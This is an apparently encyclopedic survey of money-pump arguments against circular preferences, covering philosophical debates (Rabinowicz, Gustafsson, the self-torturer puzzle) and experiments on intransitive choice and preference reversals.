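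In that case, an agent that followed self-regulation would refuse to pay the penny and then pay two pennies after the draw. An agent that judged every plan one draw at a time would do the same without self-regulation, and would think it had done well. Against either agent, the merchant would on average give away the same goods he took in and collect twice as much money.

He can also charge far more than pennies, as he could in the Upfront Money Pump. If the prizes are full sacks and he says he will offer slightly more than 0.9 of a sack in the later swap, the agent will give up just under a tenth of its prize in advance.

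### Before the draw or after it

The agent could avoid both payments by resolving, before the draw, to refuse the merchant twice and keep whatever it drew. Rabinowicz grants that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser. But whichever good it drew, the agent would then have to turn down a swap it preferred, so it would want to break the plan it had favoured before the draw.

Learning the result of the draw can't justify the agent's change of mind. The agent does know more when it makes the later judgement, but it knew in advance that it would want to swap whatever good it drew. Rain is a sensible reason to abandon a picnic because people would have kept to the plan if the weather had stayed dry.

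The earlier judgement looks better if the agent repeats the draw many times. If it draws 300 times and keeps every prize, it will have about a hundred of each good. If it pays two pennies to swap each prize, it will still have about a hundred of each, but will have spent $6. The case is weaker after a single draw, because an agent that has drawn A has already lost its chance of drawing B or C, and has to choose between one sack of A and one sack of C.

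Gustafsson discusses a related dispute with the philosopher Johanna Thoma, who distinguishes two standards for judging an agent's choices. By the standard of initial prospects, the agent should do well by its preferences among the prospects it had at the start. By the standard of open prospects, it should always aim for what it most prefers among the prospects it still has. If the agent refuses to pay and then draws A, the first standard supports keeping A, while the second supports swapping it for C.

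Thoma argues that a money-pump argument fails if it relies on both backward induction and the requirement that agents follow the plans they would have picked at the start. The standard of open prospects makes backward induction plausible, and that of initial prospects makes the other requirement plausible, but neither standard supports both. Gustafsson replies that his own argument needs only a weaker requirement, that agents not pay for what they could have kept for free. He also sees no reason not to adopt both standards, since they never conflict for an agent that satisfies expected utility theory.

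The standards agree for an agent that ranks A above B and B above C. Before the draw, the agent plans to keep A but swap B or C, and after the draw it still wants to do so. It will not pay the merchant to leave, because his swap helps it in two cases out of three and does no harm in the third.

Gustafsson concludes that an agent forced to violate one of the standards is irrational. A defender of circular preferences can answer that only one of the standards is a requirement of rationality, but would then have to say which. An agent that follows only the standard of open prospects will pay the merchant.

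An agent that follows only the standard of initial prospects has to choose a plan before the draw, and its preferences among plans may be circular. Suppose it is setting a lock that will prevent it from swapping. If it considers one draw at a time, it would prefer to add an exception for B, then one for C, and then one for A. The lock would then no longer prevent any swaps, and the agent would prefer the lock it started with.

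## The self-torturer and the married couple: whether being exploitable shows irrationality

Suppose a merchant can make even a far-sighted agent with circular preferences pay for something it already had. Whether this counts against the preferences depends partly on whether anyone could have good reasons for them. The best-known example of someone who might is the self-torturer, an imaginary patient in a thought experiment by the philosopher Warren Quinn.

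Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, described a portable device that passes an electric current through the body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the man who wears it can't feel any difference between one setting and the next. Each week he may turn the dial up by one setting, for which he gets $10,000, or leave it alone. He may never turn it down. At the start of each week he can try out different settings, so he knows what the higher ones are like.

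Each turn brings him $10,000 and no discomfort that he can feel. But settings far enough apart do feel different, and the highest ones hurt so much that he would gladly give up his fortune to return to 0. If each number stands for a setting together with the money earned by reaching it, his preferences are

1 ≻ 0, 2 ≻ 1, …, 1000 ≻ 999, but 0 ≻ 1000

The doctors could turn this into a full money pump by selling him the way back to 0 for $10 million and one dollar.

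Quinn thought most people are in a similar position, since they like to eat but also care about their appearance. White (2017) gives the example of doughnuts. Eating one today has a definite benefit and does negligible harm, but the harm from eating them regularly outweighs all those brief pleasures.

Foresight may not help the self-torturer. Leaving the dial alone one week doesn't cancel the next week's offer, so the doctors resemble the merchant who repeats refused offers. Suppose the self-torturer knows that the offers will stop after 1,000 weeks. In the last week he will turn the dial, because he gains $10,000 and feels no difference. In any earlier week, if he expects to turn it every later week whatever he does now, turning it now will leave him $10,000 richer and one setting higher from then on, a difference he will never feel. So he turns the dial every week and ends in agony.

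*Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (Tenenbaum and Raffman) raises the payment to $100,000 and ends the offers at the first refusal. Backward induction then protects the self-torturer better. He may accept some offers, but he won't end up with something he likes less than his starting point, because he could have kept that by refusing the first one.

Tenenbaum and Raffman consider the self-torturer's preferences ordinary. Most people prefer more money to less, and most would not accept a long period of torture for any sum. Under standard decision theory, he is irrational because his preferences cycle, but Tenenbaum and Raffman find this unsatisfying without an explanation of what is wrong with how he judges the settings.

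### Where the self-torturer should stop

Quinn advises the self-torturer to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. To find one, he can compare only dial settings far enough apart to feel different, such as 0, 100, 200 and so on. If these comparisons give him a non-circular ranking with 300 at the top, he should stop at 300 with $3 million, although he would still prefer 301 to 300.

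White calls plan-based solutions like this one the most common kind but finds them incomplete, partly because comparing every seventieth setting instead would give a different stopping point. The self-torturer also needs a reason to refuse a turn he prefers to make, which is the usual difficulty with sticking to a plan.

Tenenbaum and Raffman look for that reason in the self-torturer's wider aims. They treat a life free of serious pain as a vague project, which, like writing a book, a person doesn't complete or ruin at any definite moment. Someone with such a project must do enough to carry it out, but needn't act at any particular moment. The project therefore permits the self-torturer to stop at some point, even if another turn would better satisfy his preferences at that moment.

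Andreou (2020), in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, thinks earlier writers have not clearly identified the puzzle. The trouble seems to be that a series of rational choices leads the self-torturer to an option that serves his preferences worse than the one he started with. But every setting on the dial serves his preferences worse than some other setting, so he can't avoid that kind of result by stopping sooner.

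Andreou answers that the self-torturer can place each setting in a category, such as terrible, poor, good or great, as well as comparing settings with each other. Setting 300 with $3 million might be good, and so might 301 with slightly more, while 1000 is terrible whatever the payment. Rationality then requires him to avoid ending up in a lower category than necessary. He may have to settle for a setting although he prefers another, but because his preferences form a cycle, he would prefer another setting wherever he stopped.

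This account fits the self-torturer better than the professor with the three contracts. A professor who has gone round the cycle and lost $60 still has a good job, so the loss doesn't move him into a lower category. Only a loss like the one from the ruinous pump, which costs over a million dollars, would clearly do that.

Andreou (2019), in *Better than*, also separates what an agent rationally prefers from what is better. She argues that even if rational preferences can cycle, we can still suppose that "better than" does not. The self-torturer might then rationally prefer each setting to the one before, even though some settings are no better than the one before. She thinks judgements about what is better are therefore more relevant to choice than judgements about rational preference.

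### Whether his preferences really cycle

The main objection is that $10,000 does not make up for some of the turns, even though the self-torturer can't tell which ones. If all the turns together leave him worse off, it is hard to see how every turn could be worth taking.

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy developed this objection by having the self-torturer describe his pain repeatedly at different settings. Since he describes the lowest and highest settings differently, how often he uses a given description must change between some neighbouring settings. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7 per cent of the time and the next 4 per cent of the time. He should then expect slightly more pain at the higher setting, and at some point the money will no longer make up for it.

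Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the self-torturer may care only about how he feels now, and the words he would use on other occasions don't create a difference he feels now. They add that some cases involve no hidden difference between the steps. Suppose each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. A smoker who prefers to smoke each next cigarette, but thinks a lifetime of smoking isn't worth the risk, faces the same trade-off every time, so no cigarette is the first that isn't worth its risk.

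This reply is weaker than it looks. If each cigarette carries a one in 100,000 chance of harm, then smoking 100,000 of them, or twenty a day for about fourteen years, carries a risk of about 63 per cent. Suppose the smoker adds up the pleasures, weighs the harm by its probability and decides that 100,000 cigarettes aren't worth it. Then one cigarette isn't worth it either, because the total risk is less than 100,000 times the single risk. He can prefer each cigarette only by giving small chances less weight than this method requires, or by refusing to add up the pleasures. His preferences may be common, but someone who doubts the self-torturer's preferences will doubt the smoker's too.

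In *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson compares the puzzle to the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but anyone who accepts this for every grain must call five grains a heap. Philosophers disagree about whether heaps have a hidden boundary or no definite one, but they widely agree that it is false that removing one grain never makes the difference. Elson thinks the claim that one more turn is always worth the money is false in the same way.

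Tenenbaum and Raffman had anticipated this comparison, and answered that at each setting the self-torturer asks whether a little more pain is worth the payment, not whether this is the last pain he can bear. Elson replies that the boundary between turns that are worth the payment and turns that aren't can be vague too. In his simplified model, which has far fewer settings, each payment is worth 5 units, and the total harm from pain is about 1.333 raised to the power of the setting. The tenth turn then adds about 4.4 units of harm and is worth making, but the eleventh adds about 5.9 and isn't. After sixteen turns the self-torturer is worse off than at the start. A real person's values aren't this exact, so nobody could point to the turn at which he should stop, but it doesn't follow that every turn is worth making.

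Even if Elson's argument is right, someone who takes the money at every setting and would pay to return from the top still has cyclic preferences. Tenenbaum and Raffman observe that we can stipulate that a person behaves this way. Whether he is reasonable to do so is still disputed. If Elson is right, at least one of the self-torturer's preferences is a mistake, though an understandable one. But none of them need be mistaken if he may care only about differences he can feel.

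### A married couple with joint property

Rabinowicz's defense of people with circular preferences doesn't depend on the self-torturer. He thinks we should judge an attitude by the grounds for it as well as by its consequences. When options differ in several respects, a preference cycle might have good grounds, and a loss to a merchant might then not be enough to show that the cycle is irrational. To make this plausible, he describes people who lose money together although none of them is irrational.

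A wife and husband own everything jointly, but each can trade without the other's consent. The wife prefers C to A and A to B. The husband prefers B to C. Neither has circular preferences. Suppose they own A. The wife pays to swap it for C, the husband pays to swap C for B, and the wife pays to swap B for A. They own A again and have paid three fees.

Rabinowicz says that this can happen even if both spouses know what is going on. But if the merchant announces three offers and stops at the first refusal, the wife could protect them by looking ahead. She could safely take C, her favourite, if she expected her husband to pass up B, and she would refuse to start if she expected the trades to go full circle. The merchant who repeats refused offers over three rounds wouldn't exploit them either, because she could wait until the last round and then take C.

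The Upfront Money Pump, which Rabinowicz helped design twenty years later, does work against the couple. The merchant makes the first and third offers to the wife and the second to the husband.

| Offer | Who answers | Result of accepting | Result of refusing | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at once for a fee | Wife | A⁻ | B | accept |
| B for A | Husband | B | C | accept |
| C for A | Wife | C | A | accept |

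The wife would take C at the end, and the husband would take B to prevent that, so the wife pays the merchant to leave. They could have kept A for free, even though both foresaw everything and each chose sensibly given what the other would do.

Rabinowicz concludes that good coordination is desirable in a marriage, but that the lack of it doesn't make either spouse irrational. He thinks the same is true of one person at different times. People need some ability to make plans and follow them, but they don't need much of it to act rationally at each moment. On his view, rationality applies to each decision, and a series of decisions can end badly without any of them being irrational.

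Rabinowicz makes an exception for choices made at the same moment, since we expect a rational person to control all of them. Something would be deeply wrong with someone who accepted a set of bets offered together, knowing that they guaranteed a loss. But like Schick, he thinks anyone with a little logical insight would refuse the set, even if each bet looked fair by itself.

### A bettor who expects a lapse of judgement

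Rabinowicz's other parallel concerns beliefs. Suppose a woman thinks that someone may brainwash her before next week and make her too sceptical about some claim, H. She thinks there is a one-in-five chance that she will come to give H a probability of only one half. Call that event E. She also thinks that if E happens, H will really have a probability of three quarters.

This violates a principle called Reflection. According to Reflection, if she supposes that she will later give H a certain probability, she should give it that probability now, on the same supposition. The principle seems too strict for someone with good reason to distrust her later judgement. Yet a bookmaker can take her money with three bets:

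1. Today she pays $1 for a bet that returns $5 if E happens.
2. Today she pays $15 for a bet that returns $20 if H is true. She gets her $15 back if E doesn't happen.
3. Next week, if E has happened, the bookmaker gives her $10, and she must pay him $20 if H is true.

Each bet is fair by the probabilities she has when she accepts it, and the bookmaker can add a few cents to make it attractive. Leaving out those few cents, her gains and losses are:

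| | E doesn't happen | E happens, H is true | E happens, H is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −$1 | +$4 | +$4 |
| Bet 2 | $0 | +$5 | −$15 |
| Bet 3 | no bet | −$10 | +$10 |
| Total | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 |

She can foresee this loss today, but refusing the first two bets won't prevent it if the bookmaker will offer the third anyway. By her present probabilities, E has a one-in-five chance of happening, and if it does, she will lose an average of $5 on the third bet. So she already expects to lose $1 on average. The first two bets turn this average loss into a certain one, and she gains a few cents by accepting them.

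If her distrust of her later judgement is reasonable, she can be exploited without being irrational now. Rabinowicz infers that exploitability alone doesn't prove irrationality, and that this might hold for circular preferences too.

He concedes an important difference between the two cases, which Magnus Jiborn and McClennen raised with him. The bettor expects her judgement to get worse, and she already thinks the third bet is a bad one. The agent with circular preferences expects not to change. When it faces the Upfront Money Pump, it sees none of its later choices as a mistake, because it already has the preferences behind each of them.

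The married couple, like the players in Hedden's Prisoner's Dilemma, differ from this agent because their loss comes from wanting different things. If the couple adopted the wife's ranking, they would stop paying the merchant and end up with C, which the husband likes less than B. The agent's later self has no such reason to resist its earlier self.

The two parallels show that a sure loss can come from an expected lapse or from a conflict between people, so we can't infer irrational preferences from a loss without first excluding such causes. They don't establish what we can infer from a loss once we have excluded those causes.

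### Where the irrationality could lie

Gustafsson blames the loss on the agent's preferences. He relies in part on the principle that if an agent's beliefs and preferences are not irrational, any irrational series of choices must contain at least one irrational choice. Otherwise it is hard to see where the irrationality of the series would come from. An agent can't make all its choices at once, so it could never work out when to do something different from a rule that counted the series as irrational but no single choice in it.

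According to Gustafsson, the agent in the Upfront Money Pump violates the ban on paying for what it could have kept for free. He concludes that if no single choice was at fault, and the agent believed nothing unreasonable, the fault must lie in its preferences. Rabinowicz could accept that an irrational series of choices must involve a faulty choice, belief or preference, and reason in the opposite direction. If no choice was irrational, and the preferences had good grounds, then the series was not irrational either, however unfortunate its result. The disagreement is therefore mainly about the ban. For Rabinowicz, whether an agent could have kept something for free depends on how much control it has over its later choices, and he doesn't think rationality requires any particular amount of control.

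Gustafsson holds that if preferences would force someone to be irrational in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, so his verdict also covers people who never meet a merchant. By this principle, the self-torturer's preferences are irrational too. Before he puts on the device, the doctors could offer to go away for a small fee. If he refused, they would offer him $10 million to have the dial fixed permanently at 1000, then $9.99 million for 999, and so on down to $10,000 for 1, stopping if he accepted an offer. He would accept the last offer, so he would accept setting 2 before it, and so on back to 1000. He therefore pays the doctors to go away, although he could have kept both his money and his comfort by refusing every offer.

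Nobody is likely to meet such doctors, but Gustafsson's principle requires only that they be possible. Someone who thinks the self-torturer's preferences are reasonable could treat this as a reason to doubt the principle or the ban. Gustafsson can answer that preferences, like beliefs, may each look reasonable and still be irrational together. But this answer doesn't tell the self-torturer which of his thousand preferences for another turn to give up, so it doesn't provide the explanation Tenenbaum and Raffman ask for.

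### Whether the argument assumes its conclusion

In 2016, Andreou objected to the money-pump argument's usual starting assumption, that it is irrational to make choices that lead to one option when one prefers another that was available. Someone who has circular preferences among A, B and C, and must end up with one of them, will always prefer one of the other two. Anyone who thinks that circular preferences can be rational must therefore already reject this assumption, so using it against them assumes what the argument is meant to prove.

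If the assumption were true, the merchant and the series of trades would also be unnecessary. One could give the agent a single choice among the three goods and point out that it prefers another good to whichever one it takes.

Andreou thinks the money-pump argument can start from something less controversial, and Gustafsson's ban seems a fair candidate. It forbids ending up with A⁻ when one could have had A by turning down every offer, but it allows ending up with B when one would have preferred A. An agent with cyclic preferences could obey the ban in a single choice among A, A⁻, B and C by taking anything except A⁻. So the ban alone doesn't show that cyclic preferences are irrational, and the argument also needs the series of offers.

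A defender of circular preferences can say that the agent faces a dilemma, because backward induction conflicts with the ban. Andreou notes that a proof that the agent will end up with a forbidden option would show its preferences to be irrational only if blameless people never face such dilemmas. Gustafsson's principle about possible situations rules these dilemmas out, so a defender who accepts such dilemmas has to reject the principle.

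### Offering all three at once

In 2013, Gustafsson himself had argued that the merchant was unnecessary. He imagined offering Mr. S. all three academic posts in a single choice. Mr. S. will prefer another post to whichever one he takes. Foresight and planning can't help him, because there are no later trades to foresee. This version goes back to the original charge that Mr. S. can't make a rational choice.

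Levy replies that the argument assumes a link between choices from two options and choices from three. Gustafsson had pointed out that we can force Mr. S. to choose one of the posts. But Levy says that forcing him to choose doesn't settle what he prefers when all three are available. His choice is bound to disappoint him only if his preferences between pairs still apply with all three available.

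Levy uses John Broome's example of Maurice, who is planning a holiday. When offered two options at a time, Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would seem cowardly, and staying at home to Rome. This is the usual cycle, with Rome as A, mountaineering as B and home as C. But when offered all three, Maurice can happily choose Rome, since turning down the mountains for Rome seems cultured rather than cowardly.

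One could say that Maurice has no real cycle, because staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering is a different option from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. Gustafsson takes this approach, but thinks the difference Maurice may care about is whether staying at home is cowardly, not which trip he turned down. If Maurice would prefer mountaineering to staying at home even when staying at home would not be cowardly, his cycle is real, and a merchant can exploit it.

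Levy accepts that such distinctions must stop somewhere. He therefore considers someone who sees no important difference between C as an alternative to A and C as an alternative to B, and whose preferences really are circular as a result. He argues that even this person may regard C differently when both A and B are available. They could choose A without regret, although they would take C over A if those were the only options. They could also pick one of the three at random.

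Rabinowicz calls this a benign cycle, and it is a counterexample to the claim that someone with circular preferences can never choose well from the full list. Levy concludes that the money-pump argument fails whether the agent faces one choice or several. But his reply is about three-way choices, and a merchant who offers two things at a time can also exploit an agent whose cycle is benign.

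## Experiments with people whose choices cycle

The professor, Jones and the self-torturer are imaginary, so their cases don't show whether real people have stable cycles, or whether anyone has taken money from people who do. A single cycle is weak evidence of a stable one, because careless answers can produce it. Suppose someone chooses between A and B, then B and C, then C and A. Two of the eight possible sets of answers form a cycle, so a person with no preferences who flips a coin for each choice will cycle a quarter of the time.

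A person whose ranking changes between answers can do so slightly more often. Suppose that each time they answer, they have an ordinary ranking that is equally likely to be A ≻ B ≻ C, B ≻ C ≻ A or C ≻ A ≻ B. Two of the three rankings put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. The chance that their three answers form the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A is therefore 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 30 per cent.

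The psychologist Amos Tversky reported in 1969 that he had induced systematic cycles in his subjects' choices. He declined to call the subjects irrational without first comparing the losses from their shortcuts with the effort of choosing more carefully. Later researchers questioned whether such reports showed real cycles. Among them were Regenwetter and colleagues, who in 2011 set out a stricter statistical method for finding cycles. When Birnbaum and Diecidue asked people the same questions twice in 2015, very few repeated the same cycle.

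### Lotteries designed to produce cycles

Tversky had complained that consistent cycles would be hard to find without a theory of which options to offer. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, drew on a mathematical puzzle from 1959. In their example, a fund manager rewards a broker for choosing whichever of two portfolios earns more. Portfolio A earns $4 million with probability 2/3 and otherwise $1 million, B earns $3 million for certain, and C earns $5 million with probability 1/3 and otherwise $2 million. A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three, and C beats A five times in nine. A broker who wants the reward should therefore choose in a cycle.

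They gave 100 students at the University of Warwick eleven sets of three lotteries, two lotteries at a time, and later repeated every question. Each student played out one randomly drawn answer for cash. One set produced far more cycles than the others:

| Lottery | Prizes |
|---|---|
| A | £15 with probability 2/3, £3 with probability 1/3 |
| B | £27 with probability 1/3, £5 with probability 2/3 |
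| C | £10 for certain |

Over the two rounds, the students chose A over B 73 per cent of the time, B over C 64.5 per cent and C over A 71.5 per cent. Fifty-nine of them cycled in the first round and sixty in the second, about twice as many as coin flips or changing rankings would produce. Most of these cycles ran in the opposite direction to the broker's, so the puzzle doesn't explain the choices, even though it helped in finding the lotteries.

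In nine of the other sets, between 18 and 30 per cent of answers formed cycles, which taken alone could be noise. The remaining set, a control modelled on older experiments, produced 6 per cent. Every student cycled at least once outside the control, but this is weak evidence, since someone flipping coins would almost certainly do so in twenty attempts.

The repeated questions are more informative. In the set shown above, 31 students gave the same three answers both times, and 26 of them had a cycle. Excluding the control, there were 366 cases in which a student repeated all three answers, and 117 of these (32 per cent) were cycles. Random answers would produce cycles 25 per cent of the time, and people with one fixed ranking who made occasional mistakes would produce fewer. The students who changed their answers least averaged 6.2 cycles out of a possible 20, compared with 4.6 for the others.

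Changing rankings could still explain the repeated cycles, but they don't fit the students' answers when all three lotteries were shown together. Of those answers, 48.5 per cent put C first. Anyone with an ordinary ranking who puts C first also ranks it above B, so the students should have chosen C over B at least that often, but they did so only 35.5 per cent of the time. They may have seen the lotteries differently when all three were available, as Maurice did with his holidays.

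Some people seem to have stable cycles, but a merchant would have to choose his goods carefully. When Butler and Pogrebna tried a variant in which A's lowest prize was £5, B's was £3 and B's top prize was £30, cycles fell from 119 out of 200 to 42. Even with the best set, only about a quarter of the students gave the same cycle twice.

How people look at the options also affects whether their choices cycle. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (*Psychological Review*, July 2026) reports three experiments in which each choice appeared on a single display. Some people's choices violated transitivity, in ways that two simple rules of thumb accounted for. But people were much more likely to choose transitively when the display made it easy to combine each option's features into one overall judgement. Someone who gives each option an overall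 value can rank the options by that value. Mr. S.'s preferences cycled because he compared the jobs two at a time, first on rank and then on salary.

### When choices and prices disagree

The experimenters who traded against their subjects exploited a related inconsistency called preference reversal. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 male students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets. One bet in each pair was fairly safe, such as a 99 per cent chance of winning $4, and the other was a long shot, such as a 33 per cent chance of winning $16. Later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Nearly three-quarters of them put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. This mismatch occurred in 42.5 per cent of all answers and the opposite mismatch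 in only 3 per cent, although slips should produce both.

The student chooses the safe bet (A) over the long shot (B), but prices B above a sum of cash (C) and A below it. This is the usual cycle only if the student would choose as those prices imply, taking B over C and C over A.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, tested this by also having people choose between each bet and the cash. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, a review of these experiments, reports that only 10 per cent of the 620 reversals in which the cash amount lay between the two prices were true cycles. In almost two-thirds, the person preferred the cash to both bets, even though they had priced the long shot above it. The reversals therefore happened mainly because people overpriced long shots. If a merchant offered these people one swap at a time, using the same sum of cash,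 nine in ten would turn down at least one of the swaps he needed.

Error may explain more of this than the early results suggested. In a later reassessment, *Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz found that when people have a financial reason to answer truthfully, a model of stable preferences with some error fits the data as well as any model could.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also explained the money pump to some of their subjects. After an experiment in which 14 students played for real winnings, they interviewed 11 who had shown reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing how the pump worked, and two refused to change anything.

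In Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript of one interview, a student prices the long shot at 550 points and the safe bet at 400. The experimenter talks him through buying the long shot for 550 and swapping it for the safe bet. He remarks that he is losing money, but still agrees to sell the safe bet for 401, which leaves him 149 points down. He then asks how many times they are going to do this. An agent using backward induction would need to know that before making the first trade. The student admits that his answers don't fit together, but says he would still be happier playing the safe bet, and that 399 points would be too little for the long shot.

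### Trading against subjects for real money

Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, carried out such trades. According to Braga, their subjects chose between six pairs of bets and priced all twelve, then repeated both tasks. In one group, the experimenters put each subject through the cycle of trades once for every pair with a reversal. Someone who had chosen the safe bet, but priced it at $3 and the long shot at $5, had to buy the long shot for $5, swap it for the safe bet and sell that for $3. The subject thus lost $2 of a $7 starting stake. A second group did the same tasks without these trades.

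| Group | Reversals per subject, first run | Second run | Average size of a reversal, first run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumped | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |
| Not pumped | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |

The size of a reversal is the difference between the two prices, which is also what the subject loses when pumped. Multiplying the averages suggests that the pumped group's losses fell by nearly two-thirds between the runs. But practice explains part of this drop, because the amount the experimenters could have taken from the group that wasn't pumped also fell, by more than a third.

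The subjects knew that the experimenters could make any trade consistent with their answers, but not that the experimenters would trade in a circle. The pumped group made more reversals than the other group in the first run, so they don't seem to have foreseen this. The improvement in the second run is evidence of learning after a loss rather than foresight.

Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, made the lesson more obvious. They gave 83 people three pairs of bets, one pair at a time. If a person's choice and prices disagreed, the experimenters led that person through the cycle of trades for real money, then presented the same pair again until the answers agreed. Braga reports that 29 people reversed on the first pair and took an average of 1.7 rounds to stop.

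Sixteen people reversed on the second pair of bets and seven on the third. Before the third pair, the experimenters had pumped 40 of the 83 people at least once. One of those 40 reversed on the third pair, compared with six of the 43 who had never been pumped. People therefore applied what they had learned to new bets, although some had to lose more than once to learn it.

These subjects also knew that they might have to trade on the terms they had stated. The experimenters did not list the trades before the first round, but because the same pair came back, anyone who had just lost money could predict the next round exactly. The later rounds therefore test foresight to some extent, but only in people who had already experienced the pump.

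In both experiments, subjects had to honour their stated choices and prices, so they couldn't stop halfway, as a sophisticated chooser does when it takes C and turns down B. They could protect themselves only by giving different answers. Chu and Chu's subjects also never got to play the bets, so they had no reason to care which one they preferred and may have learned only to make their answers consistent.

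Other experiments suggest that people can learn without losing money. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes one by Cherry and Shogren in which people only heard hypothetical examples of money pumps, and they too gave more consistent answers afterwards. This comes closer to showing foresight, but learning about pumps in general is different from working out where a particular list of offers leads.

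People may not learn the same lesson from ordinary trading. In 1996 Cox and Grether held repeated auctions in which people sold bets for real money. In one type of auction, 75 per cent of those who chose the safe bet priced the long shot higher in the first sale, but only 28 per cent did so in the fifth. Loomes and colleagues suspected sellers were merely copying earlier prices, which would lower their prices for long shots. When the researchers controlled for this in their own repeated markets, the reversals between choice and price did not fade.

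They add that, outside the laboratory, people usually meet an open money pump only in a confidence trick. Their protection probably comes more from a simple rule that sets a Schelling fence at zero trades, such as never answering unsolicited offers at the door, than from consistent preferences.

### How much a grocer could take

In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) used two years of supermarket records from 494 households in an American city to calculate how much money an imaginary trader could have taken from each household.

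Suppose eggs cost $1 and butter $2 in one month, and a household buys one box of eggs and two packs of butter for $5. The next month the prices are swapped, and it buys two boxes and one pack, again for $5. In each month, the other month's basket would have cost only $4. A trader who could buy each basket at the other month's prices and sell it to the household for the $5 it paid would make $2 on $10 of spending, or 20 per cent.

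By this test, 396 of the 494 households were inconsistent at some point. A trader could typically take about 6 per cent of spending in the months involved, or $12.80 on an average monthly food bill of $213. But the records cover 26 four-week periods, or 325 possible pairs, and the typical inconsistent household contradicted itself in only two of those pairs.

All but one of the 396 households had contradicted themselves between just two baskets. Since nobody can strictly prefer each of two things to the other, these contradictions suggest mistakes, changing tastes or faulty records more than a lasting cycle among three goods. Echenique and colleagues looked for changing tastes by comparing ice cream purchases across the seasons but found no sign of them.

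Faulty records are a serious possibility, because the researchers used shelf prices and some shoppers had coupons. Errors as large as the usual coupon discounts could account for every inconsistency in the data. The researchers acknowledge that their test tends to excuse too much, but even when they assumed errors a fifth as large, it rejected only about 5 per cent of the cases. Random choice is a less likely explanation, because only three or four of 494 simulated households contradicted themselves when they divided the same budgets at random.
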